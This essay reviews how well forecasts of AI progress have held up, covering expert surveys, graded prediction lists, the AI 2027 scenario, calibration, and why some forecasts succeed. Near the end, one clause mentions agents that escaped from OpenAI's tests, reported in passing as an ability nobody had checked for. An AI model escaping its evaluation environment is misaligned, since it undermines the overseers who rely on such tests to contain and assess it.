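Forecasters have been both too optimistic and too cautious about AI. In a 2016 survey of 352 experts, the median dates for 12 milestones were too early for six and too late for six, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* reports that AI advanced more slowly in games and robotics than the experts had expected, and faster in language and programming. When researchers repeated the survey in mid-2022, experts thought some writing tasks were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months.

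### A review that found the opposite

Every year Jessica Taylor collects public predictions about AI and grades the old ones. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she found that nine of the 12 predictions she graded about 2025 had overestimated progress. These included Amodei's claim about code, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single person, and a prediction that a new agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Only one, her own, underestimated it. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of the hard tasks on a list.

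Taylor herself gives the main reason, which is that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it. Suppose 100 people forecast a test score, their median is 40%, ten of them say 80% or more, and the result is 50%. The organizers of a forecasting tournament would compare the result with the median and conclude that the forecasters were too cautious, while a reviewer who had collected only the ten highest forecasts would find ten overestimates.

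The website *AI Forecast Ledger* openly selects forecasts this way, recording what it calls the loudest predictions. By August 2026, only the olympiad gold forecast had come true out of the five it had settled, according to its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). One of the misses was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outdo radiologists within five years.

The questions also differ. Tournament forecasters mostly predict a number on an existing scale, whereas the predictions in Taylor's list often describe a sweeping change, such as the arrival of AGI. A model can gain 40 points on a benchmark without replacing any workers. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because revenue is also an effect on the world and forecasters underestimated it badly.

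A single set of predictions can underestimate some developments and overestimate others. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, put the largest AI company's revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion, but he also reports that events overall had moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, thought in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that coding agents had possibly been slightly more reliable than it expected, and that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the three to nine months it had predicted.

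Many forecasters, optimists and sceptics alike, were too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025) asked visitors to his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

### What separates the good forecasts from the bad

The accurate numerical forecasts, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4's loss, extended a measured trend over a known distance. The AI Digest's respondents were predicting results one year ahead on benchmarks with recent scores. Most of the accurate statements made in words rather than numbers, including OpenAI's about cyber ability and its research intern, were imprecise.

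Most of the large underestimates followed a change of method that the forecaster did not know about or had not allowed for, such as those behind Google's score on MATH, AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's olympiad gold. In other cases the developer had not been checking for such abilities, as with GPT-3 writing programs and the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests.

Some forecasters also had the right data and read it wrongly. Todd admits that in early 2025 he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when on a steady trend it is closer to a doubling. Someone who sees those two scores in successive years and adds two points a year expects 10% three years later. Someone who doubles the score each year expects 32%. (Doubling has to slow down as the score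 nears 100%, so it is a guide only to the early part of the climb.)

Results often fell short of predictions when they depended on more than the model's answers. The novices in the biology trial had to work with their hands, and Amodei's forecast required companies to change how they write software. Orion is an exception because the model itself fell short.

Forecasts of how people would respond to AI erred in both directions. OpenAI expected more misuse of GPT-2 than it saw and far fewer ChatGPT users than it got. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated how much customers would pay and overestimated how much the public would worry.
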